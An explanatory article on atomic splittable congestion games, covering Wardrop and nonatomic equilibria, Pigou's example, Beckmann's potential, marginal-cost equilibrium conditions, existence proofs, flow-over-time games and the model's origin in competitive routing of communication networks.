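# Atomic splittable congestion games: definition, origin in network routing, and how they differ from nonatomic games

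## Congested networks and Wardrop's equilibrium

An atomic splittable congestion game is a mathematical model of a network shared by a finite number of players, such as freight companies that ship goods by sea, rail and road, or network operators that forward data. Each player has a sizeable amount of traffic to send, may divide it over several routes, and wants to keep its own total cost low. Links become slower or more expensive as they carry more traffic, so a player's best routing depends on what the others do, which makes the situation a game in the sense of game theory. The model extends a theory that transport researchers and economists developed for road traffic in the 1950s, in which every traveller is too small to affect the cost of a road.

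### Networks, loads and costs

A network consists of nodes, such as road junctions or routers, and links that join them. The load $x_e$ on a link $e$ is the amount of traffic on it, and the link's cost function $c_e$ gives the cost per unit of traffic at that load, $c_e(x_e)$. Cost often means travel time, but it can also include money. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, put a price on each unit of delay so that one function covers both delay and freight charges. The theory assumes little more than that cost functions are continuous, never negative, and never fall as the load grows. Road engineers commonly use polynomials of degree 4. For a queue with capacity $k_e$, a usual choice is $1/(k_e - x_e)$, which grows without bound as the load approaches capacity. Game theorists use the more general term "resource" for anything whose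 use becomes costlier as more traffic uses it, and in a routing game the resources are the links.

An origin-destination pair consists of two points between which traffic must travel, and its demand is the fixed amount of that traffic. A flow specifies how much of the demand takes each available route. The flow determines the load on each link, which is the total traffic on all routes that use the link. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its links at those loads, so if two routes share a bridge, more traffic on one slows both.

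Adding up the cost of all traffic gives the social cost,

$$C(x) = \sum_e x_e\, c_e(x_e),$$

and the social optimum is the flow that makes this total as small as possible. A central controller with command over every vehicle would choose it. Where travellers or firms decide for themselves, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. Nothing in the two definitions makes an equilibrium coincide with the optimum, and in congested networks it usually does not.

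### Wardrop's principle

In the early 1950s, planners judged a proposed road by assuming some speeds for it and then sending every vehicle by the quickest route. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, pointed out that speed depends on flow, so moving traffic onto the new road changes the speeds the forecast assumed. He set out two rules by which traffic might divide itself among routes. Under the equal-times rule, the journey times on all the routes in use are the same, and lower than a single vehicle would meet on any unused route. Under the minimum-average rule, the average journey time is as low as it can be.

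The equal-times rule is what people now mean by Wardrop's principle, and a flow that satisfies it is a Wardrop equilibrium. Wardrop thought it a likely description of real traffic, which should settle into a state where no driver can shorten the journey by picking another route, though he granted that comfort and the condition of the road sway drivers too. The minimum-average rule describes the social optimum when cost is time. Later writers relaxed his wording slightly to allow for ties: an unused route may cost as much as the routes in use, so long as it is not cheaper. If $c_P(x)$ stands for the cost of route $P$ under the flow $x$, the condition is that

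$$c_P(x) \le c_Q(x)$$

whenever $P$ carries traffic and $Q$ is any other route between the same two points.

Wardrop also showed how to find such a flow on parallel routes. He gave route $i$ the journey time $b_i/(1 - q_i/p_i)$, where $q_i$ is the added traffic on the route, $b_i$ is its journey time without added traffic, and $p_i$ is the added traffic at which the journey time would become infinite. If all the routes in use have the same journey time $t$, then each carries $q_i = p_i(1 - b_i/t)$. The quickest route therefore takes all the added traffic until its journey time matches that of the next quickest, which then begins to take traffic, and so on. In a hypothetical example with three routes, he found that the minimum-average rule saved rather little time over the equal-times rule. For whole networks, where the mathematics is much harder, he only suggested that the same two rules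 could apply between any two points.

Wardrop's equilibrium involves a small approximation, because a driver who changes route adds one vehicle to the new route and should compare the present cost of the old route with the slightly higher cost the new one will have after the move. Suppose that $N$ equal drivers make up one unit of traffic. A single switch raises the load on a link of the new route by $1/N$ and its cost by about $c_e'(x_e)/N$, where $c_e'$ is the slope of the cost function. With 10,000 drivers and a link whose cost equals its load, the increase is 0.0001, while the link's cost can be as high as 1. As $N$ grows, the correction vanishes and each driver can take the costs of the routes as given. A nonatomic game is the idealised limit, with a continuum of travellers, none of whom affects costs alone. In this game the Wardrop equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the travellers,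 a connection that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper noted in 1958, according to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004).

The economists Beckmann and McGuire (1955) made the assumption explicit in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*. They analysed the individual road user as someone who treats traffic conditions as unaffected by their own choice, and only then asked how everyone's choices combine to produce those conditions. They recognised that a large trucking enterprise can noticeably change the traffic around its terminals, and so can an army on the move. Atomic games model such cases, but Beckmann and McGuire set them aside as "deviations from the norm", to be handled by altering the basic model.

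### Pigou's example

Even a network with two links can have a Wardrop equilibrium that wastes time. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a choice between two roads in 1920, and Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, uses this example as the starting point for the theory. One unit of traffic must travel from an origin to a destination, and two links join them directly. Link 1 takes time $x$ to travel when its load is $x$. Link 2 takes time 1 whatever its load, like a long but wide road that never clogs.

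If some of the traffic takes link 2, link 1 carries less than the full unit and costs less than 1, so the travellers on link 2 would do better to switch. In the only equilibrium, everyone takes link 1 and both links cost 1. The social cost is $1 \times 1 = 1$.

A controller who put $x$ on link 1 and the remaining $1 - x$ on link 2 would face the social cost

$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1,$$

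which is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals $3/4$. Half of the travellers then pay $1/2$ and the other half pay 1. Compared with the equilibrium nobody is worse off and half are much better off, yet the arrangement would not last without the controller, because each traveller on link 2 could see a link that costs half as much. The waste arises because an extra unit of traffic on link 1 adds $2x$ to the social cost, of which the newcomer bears $x$; the other $x$ is the delay that the newcomer imposes on those already there. Travellers who look only at their own cost keep joining link 1 long after the total has begun to rise.

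In Pigou's example, the social cost at equilibrium is $4/3$ times the social cost at the optimum. In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed using such ratios to measure the harm done by uncoordinated choice, and the measure soon became known as the price of anarchy. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the largest ratio of social cost at equilibrium to social cost at the optimum over all games in the class. Pigou's example therefore proves only that the price of anarchy is at least $4/3$ for any class that contains it. For nonatomic games whose cost functions are straight lines, the price of anarchy is exactly $4/3$, whatever the network's size or structure, but it can be much larger when cost functions are steeply curved.

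### Beckmann's function

Wardrop gave a condition for equilibrium but no general method for finding one in a network. In *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) formulated an optimisation problem whose solution is the equilibrium. They seem to have done so without relying on Wardrop's principles. Boyce (2003), in *Background, Context and Reaction to Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, notes that they cited Wardrop's paper, but not for its principles of route choice, and that none of the book's nine reviewers saw the importance of the formulation. Their version let the demand for travel vary with its cost. Others later worked out the simpler version with fixed demand, which is the relevant one here.

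Beckmann's function adds up, link by link, the area under the cost curve from zero to the present load:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_e \int_0^{x_e} c_e(z)\, dz.$$

A flow is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when it makes $\Phi$ as small as possible. To see why, move a tiny amount $\delta$ of traffic from a route $P$ to a route $Q$ with the same origin and destination. The derivative of each integral is the link's present cost, so every link on $Q$ adds $\delta$ times its cost to $\Phi$ and every link on $P$ subtracts $\delta$ times its cost:

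$$\text{change in } \Phi \approx \delta\,\bigl(c_Q(x) - c_P(x)\bigr).$$

If $P$ carries traffic and costs more than $Q$, the change is negative, so $x$ was not a minimum. At a minimum, every route in use must therefore be a cheapest route. The converse also holds. Since costs never fall with load, $\Phi$ is convex, so a flow that no small shift of traffic can improve is a minimum.

In Pigou's example, $\Phi = x^2/2 + (1 - x)$ has slope $x - 1$, which is negative until $x$ reaches 1, so the minimum puts all traffic on link 1, as in the equilibrium. The social cost $x^2 + (1 - x)$ differs only in its first term, but its minimum is at $x = 1/2$. The integral counts each unit of traffic at the cost the link had when that unit joined, as if the link filled gradually and later arrivals did not slow earlier ones, whereas social cost counts every unit at the final cost.

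Wardrop equilibria are the minima of a continuous convex function on a closed and bounded set of flows, so at least one always exists. Where there are several, Roughgarden shows that each link has the same cost in all of them, and so the social cost is also the same. If the cost functions are strictly increasing, the link loads are unique, although different divisions of the traffic among routes may produce them. Computers can minimize convex functions efficiently, and Hoefer concludes from this in the lecture slides *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* that a Wardrop equilibrium can be computed to any fixed precision in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

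### Who chooses, and what can be divided

In a nonatomic game, it hardly matters whether a single traveller can split between routes, because each traveller is negligible and the traffic as a whole can divide in any proportion. With a few large players it does matter, and games in which players can split their traffic are quite different from games in which they cannot. Both kinds are atomic, which means only that a player's demand is large enough to affect the cost of the resources it uses. The term can mislead because it suggests something that cannot be divided. Roughgarden in fact uses "atomic" for games in which each player must keep its traffic together, so a reader who moves between papers has to check which sense an author intends.

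The atomic unsplittable game descends from the congestion games that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player picks one route and sends everything along it. When all players have one unit of traffic, there is again a function that does the work of Beckmann's, with the integral replaced by a sum:

$$\sum_e \bigl(c_e(1) + c_e(2) + \dots + c_e(x_e)\bigr).$$

When a player changes route, the sum gains the term $c_e(x_e + 1)$ for every link the player joins and loses $c_e(x_e)$ for every link it leaves. These are the costs the player takes on and gives up, so the sum changes by exactly as much as the player's own cost. A function with this property is called a potential function. Because the players have only finitely many combinations of routes, at least one minimizes the sum, and from there no player can lower its cost by changing route.

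When players have large indivisible demands, equilibria of the same game can differ in cost, which cannot happen with negligible travellers. Suppose two players with half a unit each use Pigou's network. If both take link 1, each has a cost of 1 per unit and would gain nothing by switching, so this is an equilibrium with social cost 1. If they take different links, the player on link 2 has a cost of 1 per unit and would still have a cost of 1 after switching, so this is also an equilibrium, with social cost $3/4$. With unequal demands there may be no equilibrium. Roughgarden gives a four-node network, with players of one and two units, in which at least one player can always gain by switching routes.

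In the atomic splittable game the players are just as large and just as few, but each may divide its demand among its routes in any proportion. Which model fits depends on the application. Cominetti and colleagues observe that a shipper can normally send different packets by different routes, while some companies insist on a single route so that nothing gets lost, and that communication protocols differ in the same way. Unlike a small driver, a company with a lot of freight on a congested link may deliberately send part of it by a slower route so that the rest travels faster. Wardrop's rule that all routes in use have equal travel times then no longer holds.

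## The definition of the game and its equilibrium condition

A company may slow down some of its goods to speed up the rest. To model this choice, the game must let each player split its traffic in a full range of ways and must measure the player's total delay across all of that traffic.

### Players, resources and splits

In *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Harks (2026) defines the game by a finite set of players $i = 1, \dots, n$, a finite set of resources, a cost function $c_e$ for each resource $e$, and a set $K_i$ of feasible splits for each player $i$. A split $x_i$ lists the loads $x_{i,e}$ that player $i$ puts on the resources. All players on resource $e$ have the same cost per unit of load, $c_e(x_e)$, where $x_e$ is the total load on $e$.

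In a network, player $i$ splits its demand $d_i$ by choosing an amount $f_{i,P} \ge 0$ for every route $P$ between its origin and its destination, and these amounts determine its load on each link:

$$\sum_P f_{i,P} = d_i, \qquad x_{i,e} = \sum_{P \text{ uses } e} f_{i,P}.$$

Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, point out that a player could equally well decide at each node how to split its traffic among the outgoing links. Since costs depend only on link loads, two route plans that produce the same loads are interchangeable.

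The resources need not be links. In *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks and Timmermans, 2015), each player has a list of allowed sets of resources and can split its demand among them in any fractions. In a routing game, the allowed sets are routes. For a player who has to keep several sites connected, they are the sets of links that connect all the sites. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) uses a variant that caps how much of a player's demand may go to each group of resources. Both papers also let two players have different cost functions on the same resource, as they might if one minds delay more.

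In all these versions, the set of feasible splits is convex, and most of the theory depends on this. If a player can ship its goods by plan 1 or by plan 2, it can also send half by each, or divide them in any other proportion. The set is also closed and bounded, because loads cannot be negative or exceed the demand.

Player $i$ pays for each unit at the cost of the resources it uses, so its total cost is

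$$C_i(x) = \sum_e x_{i,e}\, c_e(x_e).$$

The social cost is the sum of these costs over all players. A set of splits $x$, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player $i$ can lower $C_i$ by switching alone to another split in $K_i$. If there is only one player, that player's best split is the social optimum.

### Splitting and randomising

A split demand is easy to confuse with a mixed strategy, in which a player randomises over actions, because the shares of the demand and the probabilities of the actions both add up to one. *Finite composite games* (Sorin and Wan, 2015) compares the two. In the unsplittable game, the number 1/2 next to a link can mean that the player sends all their traffic by that link with probability 1/2, whereas in the splittable game it means that half of their traffic is certain to go by that link. The split is therefore a pure strategy, meaning a single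 action chosen without randomising.

Splitting traffic between links and randomising over them have different costs. Suppose that one player controls the entire unit of traffic in Pigou's network, where the cost per unit of traffic equals the load on link 1 and is always 1 on link 2. If the player sends half the traffic on each link, it reaches the social optimum, with a cost of $3/4$. If it tosses a coin to choose one link for the whole unit, the cost is 1 whichever link it chooses. Randomising keeps all of the player's traffic on one link and only makes other players uncertain which link that will be.

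Sorin and Wan find that when two players with half a unit of traffic each play the splittable game, both send two-thirds of their traffic by link 1, so the load there is 2/3. In the unsplittable game, one player sends everything by link 1, and the other may choose between the links with any probabilities, because either link would cost it 1. That player's expected cost is linear in its probabilities, because the cost of taking link 1 does not depend on how likely the player was to take it. A splitting player's cost is nonlinear in the amount it sends by each link, because the cost per unit on a link depends on how much of its own traffic it puts there.

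### Marginal cost

To find the best split, a player has to know what one more unit on a resource would add to its bill. Let $q$ be the player's own load on resource $e$ and $r$ the load of all the others, which the player takes as given. The player pays $q\,c_e(q + r)$ there. If it adds a small amount $\delta$, the cost per unit rises by about $\delta\, c_e'(q + r)$, and the player now pays about

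$$(q + \delta)\bigl(c_e(q + r) + \delta\, c_e'(q + r)\bigr) \approx q\,c_e(q + r) + \delta\,\bigl(c_e(q + r) + q\,c_e'(q + r)\bigr),$$

where the approximation drops the tiny term in $\delta^2$. Per unit added, the increase is the player's marginal cost:

$$\mu_{i,e}(x) = c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\, c_e'(x_e).$$

The term $c_e(x_e)$ is the delay of the added unit itself. The term $x_{i,e}\, c_e'(x_e)$ is the extra delay that the added unit imposes on the player's own traffic, since each of the player's $x_{i,e}$ units already on the edge slows by $c_e'(x_e)$. The other players' traffic slows by the same amount per unit, but the player ignores this. A controller minimizing everyone's total delay would count it too, and would use $c_e(x_e) + x_e\, c_e'(x_e)$. Wardrop's negligible traveller has no other traffic to slow down and considers only $c_e(x_e)$. The delay an atomic player counts lies between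 these two amounts, and is closer to the controller's when the player has a larger share of the edge's load.

Steep cost functions make the player's size matter more. If the cost is proportional to the fourth power of the load, the marginal cost is $c_e(x_e)(1 + 4s)$, where $s$ is the player's share of the load. A company with half of the traffic on such a road acts as if the road cost three times its actual price, and a company with one percent adds only 4 percent. For a queue with capacity $k_e$ and cost $1/(k_e - x_e)$, the marginal cost simplifies to

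$$\mu_{i,e}(x) = \frac{k_e - r}{(k_e - x_e)^2},$$

in which the numerator is the capacity that the other players leave free. As the queue fills up, the marginal cost grows with the square of the delay.

### The equilibrium condition

At an equilibrium, every route that a player uses has the lowest marginal cost, for that player, of all the routes open to it. Written out, the condition is that

$$\sum_{e \in P} \bigl(c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\, c_e'(x_e)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{e \in Q} \bigl(c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\, c_e'(x_e)\bigr)$$

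for every player $i$, every route $P$ on which it has traffic, and every other route $Q$ between its two points. Wardrop's condition is the same inequality without the terms $x_{i,e}\, c_e'(x_e)$. It compares what the routes cost, while an atomic player compares what its own bill would gain or lose.

If the condition fails for some player, that player can lower its cost by shifting a little traffic from $P$ to $Q$, so $x$ is not an equilibrium. The converse holds if each player's cost is a convex function of its own split, because then a split that no small change improves is the best one. Without convexity, a player that cannot gain from any small shift might still gain from a large one.

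Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, state the condition as a shortest-path problem in which a link's length is its marginal cost to the player, and each player uses only shortest paths. Each player has its own link lengths because a link's marginal cost depends on the player's own load there. Two companies that ship between the same two ports may therefore disagree about the best route for one more container. The routes that a single company uses may also have different travel times, which a Wardrop equilibrium does not allow.

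The condition has another form that does not mention routes and so covers every version of the game. A split $x_i$ is a best reply to the other players exactly when

$$\sum_e \mu_{i,e}(x)\,\bigl(y_{i,e} - x_{i,e}\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every feasible split } y_i \text{ in } K_i.$$

Mathematicians call a condition of this type a variational inequality. It amounts to freezing the price of each resource at the player's current marginal cost and checking that no other feasible split would be cheaper at the frozen prices. Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proves the equivalence in two steps. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

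$$C_i(y_i, x_{-i}) \ge C_i(x) + \sum_e \mu_{i,e}(x)\,(y_{i,e} - x_{i,e}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the splits of the other players. If the sum on the right is never negative, no alternative $y_i$ can cost less than $x_i$. Conversely, if the sum is negative for some $y_i$, a small step from $x_i$ towards $y_i$ lowers the player's cost, and the convexity of $K_i$ guarantees that the step is feasible.

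Adding these inequalities over all players gives a single one for the whole game. No information is lost, since letting only one player's split differ from $x$ gives back that player's own inequality. Wardrop equilibria satisfy the corresponding inequality for total loads, with the plain cost in place of the marginal cost:

$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)\,(y_e - x_e) \ge 0.$$

The two inequalities look alike but, as Sorin and Wan remark, have different origins. Wardrop's inequality follows directly from the definition of his equilibrium, which compares routes at their current costs. The inequality for atomic players is the first-order condition of an optimisation problem, and it identifies equilibria only if that problem is convex.

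### An example with a large and a small player

In Pigou's network, let player A have a demand of 3/4 and player B a demand of 1/4. Let $a$ and $b$ be their loads on link 1, so that its cost is $a + b$. This cost has slope 1, so the marginal cost of link 1 is $2a + b$ for A and $a + 2b$ for B. Link 2 has a constant cost of 1, so its marginal cost is 1 for both players.

When cost functions are straight lines, we can find the equilibrium by guessing which links each player uses, solving linear equations, and checking the result. If both players used both links, then $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$ would both equal 1, and each player would have 1/3 on link 1, which is impossible because B has only 1/4. If B instead sends everything by link 1 and A uses both links, then $b = 1/4$ and $2a + 1/4 = 1$, so $a = 3/8$. A then has 3/8 on each link, and the load on link 1 is 5/8.

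Both players meet their conditions. For A, the marginal cost of link 1 is $5/8 + 3/8 = 1$, the same as that of link 2. For B, the marginal cost of link 1 is $5/8 + 1/4 = 7/8$, which is below 1, so B is right to keep off link 2. The full cost functions confirm that no large shift would help either. Given B's choice, A pays

$$a\left(a + \tfrac14\right) + \left(\tfrac34 - a\right) = a^2 - \tfrac34 a + \tfrac34,$$

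which is smallest at $a = 3/8$. Given A's choice, B pays $b^2 - \tfrac58 b + \tfrac14$, which falls until $b = 5/16$. B would gladly send more than 1/4 by link 1 if it had more to send.

| | Demand | Load on link 1 | Load on link 2 | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.8125 |
| Player B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.625 |

The social cost is $5/8 \cdot 5/8 + 3/8 \cdot 1 \approx 0.766$, compared with 1 when every traveller is negligible and 0.75 at the optimum. Both players do better than in the negligible case, but A's cost per unit is higher than B's. A keeps half of its traffic on the slow link because moving a little of it to link 1 would save $1 - 5/8 = 3/8$ per unit moved and add the same amount to the cost of the 3/8 that A already has there. If B moved a little traffic the other way, it would lose 3/8 per unit moved, while its remaining traffic would gain at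 most 1/4. So only A keeps traffic off link 1, and B benefits from the lower congestion without holding back any of its own traffic.

Wan proves that this ordering is general on parallel links when all cost functions are convex and strictly increasing. (Pigou's constant link does not meet that assumption, though the same thing happens there.) A larger player uses every link that a smaller one uses, and sends more by it. On a link that both use, the difference between their loads is

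$$x_{A,e} - x_{B,e} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c_e'(x_e)},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the marginal costs that each player has equalised across its own links. The larger player thus puts most of its additional traffic where the cost rises slowly. Wan shows that this additional traffic pays, on average, at least as much per unit as the smaller player does. Any links that only the larger player uses are more expensive still.

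Orda and colleagues give an example in which the two players rank the links differently. Two parallel links have the cost $x_e + 1/(k_e - x_e)$ per unit, where the capacity $k_e$ is 201 on link 1 and 100 on link 2. The small player has 9.53 units to send and the large one 290. At the equilibrium, link 1 costs about 201 per unit and link 2 about 102, and the small player sends everything by link 2. The large player sends about 200 units by link 1, although it costs twice as much, and only 90 by link 2. Link 2 is nearly full, so its cost rises by about 5.5 for each added unit, compared with 2 on link 1, and the large player's marginal cost is about 600 on both. Large players therefore look for links whose delay grows slowly, while small players look for links with low delay.

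This tidy ordering by size depends on the links being parallel. Orda and colleagues also describe a four-node network in which it breaks down.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The existence proof starts from the convexity of the feasible splits and then needs each player's cost to be convex in its own choice. If the other players' load on a resource is $r$, the second derivative of $q\,c_e(q + r)$ with respect to $q$ is

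$$2c_e'(s) + q\,c_e''(s), \qquad s = q + r.$$

The usual assumption is that $x\,c_e(x)$, the cost of all traffic on the resource, is convex, which means that $2c_e'(s) + s\,c_e''(s) \ge 0$. Harks shows that each player's cost $q\,c_e(s)$ is then convex in its own load $q$, whatever the player's size. The second derivative of this cost is $2c_e'(s) + q\,c_e''(s)$, and its first term is at least zero because costs never fall with load. If $c_e''(s) \ge 0$, the second term is also at least zero. If $c_e''(s) < 0$, then $q\,c_e''(s) \ge s\,c_e''(s)$ because $q$ cannot exceed the total load $s$. The second derivative is then at least $2c_e'(s) + s\,c_e''(s)$, which is at least zero by assumption.

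Every convex cost function meets the assumption, and so do some concave ones, such as the square root of the load. The assumption fails for a cost that levels off quickly, such as $c_e(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, for which $x\,c_e(x)$ stops being convex once the load passes 2. Beyond that point extra traffic hardly slows the link, so a player may prefer to concentrate its traffic on one link rather than spread it out.

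For any combination of splits $x$, each player has at least one best reply to the other players' splits, because a continuous cost on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. Any weighted average of a player's best replies is also a best reply, because the cost is convex. Finally, if a sequence of combinations converges and a sequence of best replies to them also converges, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the combinations.

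These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some combination $x$ is among the best replies to itself. At $x$, every player has a best split given the others' splits, so $x$ is a Nash equilibrium. This argument fails for the unsplittable game because a player who must choose between two routes has two isolated options, and some of those games have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

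Orda and colleagues sketch this proof but credit the result to a more general theorem in Rosen (1965), *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists in games where each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, even if the strategies available to one player depend on what the others do. Minimising a convex cost is the same as maximising a concave payoff, so the routing game is a special case. Orda and colleagues repeat the proof because they allow infinite costs, such as the delay of a queue at full capacity. They must then assume that whenever some players have infinite costs, at least one of them can make its own cost finite by rerouting its traffic. On parallel links with capacities, this means that total capacity exceeds total demand.

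Wan gives a shorter proof that an equilibrium exists, using the variational inequality. By a standard theorem, such an inequality has a solution whenever the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded and the marginal costs are continuous. Convexity of the players' costs is needed only to show that the solution is an equilibrium.

### Traffic that moves in time

In the game as defined so far, a player's traffic occupies all the links of its route at once. In *Atomic Splittable Flow Over Time Games*, Adamik and Sering (2022) instead model traffic that takes time to travel through the network. Each link has a transit time and a capacity, and traffic that arrives faster than the capacity allows waits in a queue at the entrance. Each player's traffic enters the network at a constant rate, and the player wants as much of it as possible to reach the destination before a deadline. In the simplest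 version, players learn nothing about the state of the network during the game, so each must decide in advance how to divide its traffic at every moment.

Adamik and Sering prove that this game has no equilibrium when two identical players share two identical parallel links and each player alone supplies traffic faster than one link can carry it. In their example, each player supplies 4 units of traffic per unit of time, each link has a capacity of 2 units per unit of time, transit takes 1 unit of time, and the deadline is time 21. Each link can therefore deliver 40 units by the deadline, for a total of 80. A player can always deliver half of this total by copying the other's plan with the links swapped. Both links then receive 4 units per unit of time, and anything that enters after time 10 arrives too late.

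The copying player can do slightly better still. Suppose that the opponent always sends 2 units per unit of time into each link. The player does the same, except that early in the game it moves 3 units from link 1 to link 2. By time 9.25, link 2 has received its 40 units and link 1 only 34. The player then sends everything into link 1, at a rate of 4 against the opponent's 2, so it delivers 4 of the last 6 units. In total it delivers 41 units and the opponent 39. Adamik and Sering show that a manoeuvre of this kind beats any plan the opponent might choose. At an equilibrium each player would therefore have to deliver more than 40 units, but the two links can carry only 80 in total.

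The existence proof fails here because the convexity it requires does not hold. The player could also have moved 3 units from link 2 to link 1 and finished on link 2, again delivering 41. Averaging the two plans gives an even split from start to finish, which delivers only 40, so mixing two good plans can produce a worse one. This cannot happen in the static game, because a mixture never costs more than the more costly of the two splits.

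Silva, Lindsey, de Palma and colleagues (2017) found in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Bottleneck Model with Atomic Users* that a pure-strategy equilibrium may also not exist in William Vickrey's model of a road bottleneck, where each player chooses departure times for a fleet of vehicles.

Information about the queues restores the equilibrium, at least on parallel links. Adamik and Sering let the players see at every moment when traffic entering each link would come out. It is then an equilibrium for all players to use only the links that still deliver in time and to divide their traffic over them in proportion to capacity. Each player's share of the delivered traffic equals its share of the supply. A player that deviates cannot increase its share, because the others never send traffic into a link too late, and cannot increase the total, because it is already as large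 as the network allows.

They leave the question open for general networks and give an example of what could go wrong. One player's traffic takes 10 units of time to reach a pair of congested links, so the player must commit to a split of its traffic long before it can see the queues there. A rival whose traffic starts one unit of time away can wait to see the queues and then respond.

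## Where the model came from: competing users of communication networks

Orda and colleagues brought the atomic splittable game into communication networking in 1993, with data networks that no longer had a single owner in mind. From the start, each user in their model can measure the load on every link and adjust its own routing in response. Adamik and Sering's players reach an equilibrium once they have similar information, the state of the queues.

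### From one administration to many

Traditional computer networks had one administration and one objective, often the lowest average delay over all traffic. Many machines might share the routing, but users were passive and would accept slower service if it helped the network as a whole. By the early 1990s this no longer matched how networks were built. An internetwork joins networks that belong to different organisations and share gateways, the machines that pass traffic between them. Neighbouring companies whose wireless networks share radio spectrum are in a similar position. Such groups have no common objective for a routing protocol to optimise. The Internet's protocol chose routes based only on the network's layout, which avoided the issue.

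Orda and colleagues proposed a model in which the users compete. Each user has a stream of packets with a known average rate $d_i$ and decides what fraction of it to send over each link. The loads $x_{i,e}$ are average rates, so a user can divide its demand in any proportion even though it cannot split a packet.

Several researchers had already used game theory to study equilibria in flow control, where users of a computer network choose how fast to send and take the routes as given. Scott Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* considers a designer who controls only the switches and looks for a rule for serving packets that gives good service even when every user is selfish. A user in a flow-control game typically chooses only its sending rate, while a user in a routing game has a fixed amount to send and must choose how much to send over each link. Orda and colleagues thought that this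 larger decision made routing games hard to analyse, and they found that the standard theorems on convex games gave unsatisfactory answers even for simple networks.

### Three families of link cost

They worked with three families of cost functions, each contained in the one before. In type A, a user's cost on a link may be any function of its own load and the total load, as long as both the cost and the marginal cost rise with each load. The user's own load reflects how much it has at stake on the link, and the total load determines how well the link performs. Users may have different cost functions, for example because one pays a fee for each packet in addition to experiencing delay.

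Type B is the cost used so far, $x_{i,e}\,c_e(x_e)$, with $c_e$ convex and strictly increasing. If $c_e(x_e)$ is the average delay of a packet on the link, this product is packets per second times seconds per packet, which gives the average number of the user's packets that are on the link or waiting for it. Summing this over all links and dividing by the user's demand gives the average delay of the user's traffic. Since the demand is fixed, a user that minimises its type-B cost also minimises its average delay.

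Type C is the special case in which each link is a simple queue. Packets arrive at random, and a link of capacity $k_e$ sends them on one at a time, so the user's cost is

$$\frac{x_{i,e}}{k_e - x_e}.$$

On a link that can carry 1,000 packets per second, the average delay is 1 millisecond when the link is nearly idle, 2 milliseconds at 50 percent load, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Engineers widely used this relationship between load and delay to model links in computer networks. Because the delay grows without limit as load approaches capacity, the model needs no separate rule to stop users from overloading a link.

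### Who uses which link

For parallel links, Orda and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique for all type-A costs. They also showed that if all users have the same type-A cost functions, a user with more demand puts at least as much traffic on every link at equilibrium as a user with less. Wan's ordering by size, described above, is a later version of this result.

The proof is short. Suppose that user A sent more than user B on link 1 but less than B on link 2. The two users face the same total load on each link, so whichever of them has more traffic there has the higher marginal cost. Each also uses only links where its own marginal cost is lowest. Together these facts give

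$$\mu_{A,1} \le \mu_{A,2} < \mu_{B,2} \le \mu_{B,1} < \mu_{A,1},$$

which is impossible. A user that sends more than another on one link must therefore send at least as much on all of them, and since the loads add up to the demand, it must be the larger user. It also follows that users with equal demands split their traffic identically.

When the costs are of type C, links can also be ordered by capacity. Each user sends at least as much traffic on a link with more capacity as on one with less, and strictly more if it uses the smaller link at all, so every user of a link also uses all the larger ones. This happens because the slope of the delay $1/(k_e - x_e)$ is the square of the delay itself, so delay grows more slowly on links where it is shorter. Large and small users therefore agree on which links are better. They disagreed in the earlier example because the cost there was a queueing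 delay plus the load itself.

Suppose two links can carry 1,500 and 300 packets per second, and user A has 900 packets per second to send while user B has 300. At equilibrium, A sends 800 over the larger link and 100 over the smaller one, and B sends all 300 over the larger link.

| | Capacity | A's load | B's load | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large link | 1,500 | 800 | 300 | 2.5 ms |
| Small link | 300 | 100 | 0 | 5 ms |

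We can check this with the marginal cost given earlier for a queue, measuring traffic in hundreds of packets per second. A's marginal cost is $(15 - 3)/4^2 = 3/4$ on the large link and $3/2^2 = 3/4$ on the small one. B's is $(15 - 8)/4^2 = 7/16$ on the large link, less than the $(3 - 1)/2^2 = 1/2$ it would face on the small one.

### Taking turns

An equilibrium is a more convincing prediction if users who start elsewhere will reach it. Orda and colleagues proved that they do in the simplest case, with two users and two parallel links. The users take turns, each measuring the loads and then switching to its best split given the other's current one.

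Suppose two users, A and B, each split one unit of traffic between two links whose cost equals their load. If B puts $b$ units on link 1, A's best reply is to put $3/4 - b/2$ there, and B's best reply to A has the same form. If B starts with everything on link 1, A replies with 1/4 on that link, B then moves to 5/8, A to 7/16 and B to 17/32. A's load on link 1 keeps rising and B's keeps falling, and both approach the equilibrium value of 1/2, with each step halving the remaining distance.

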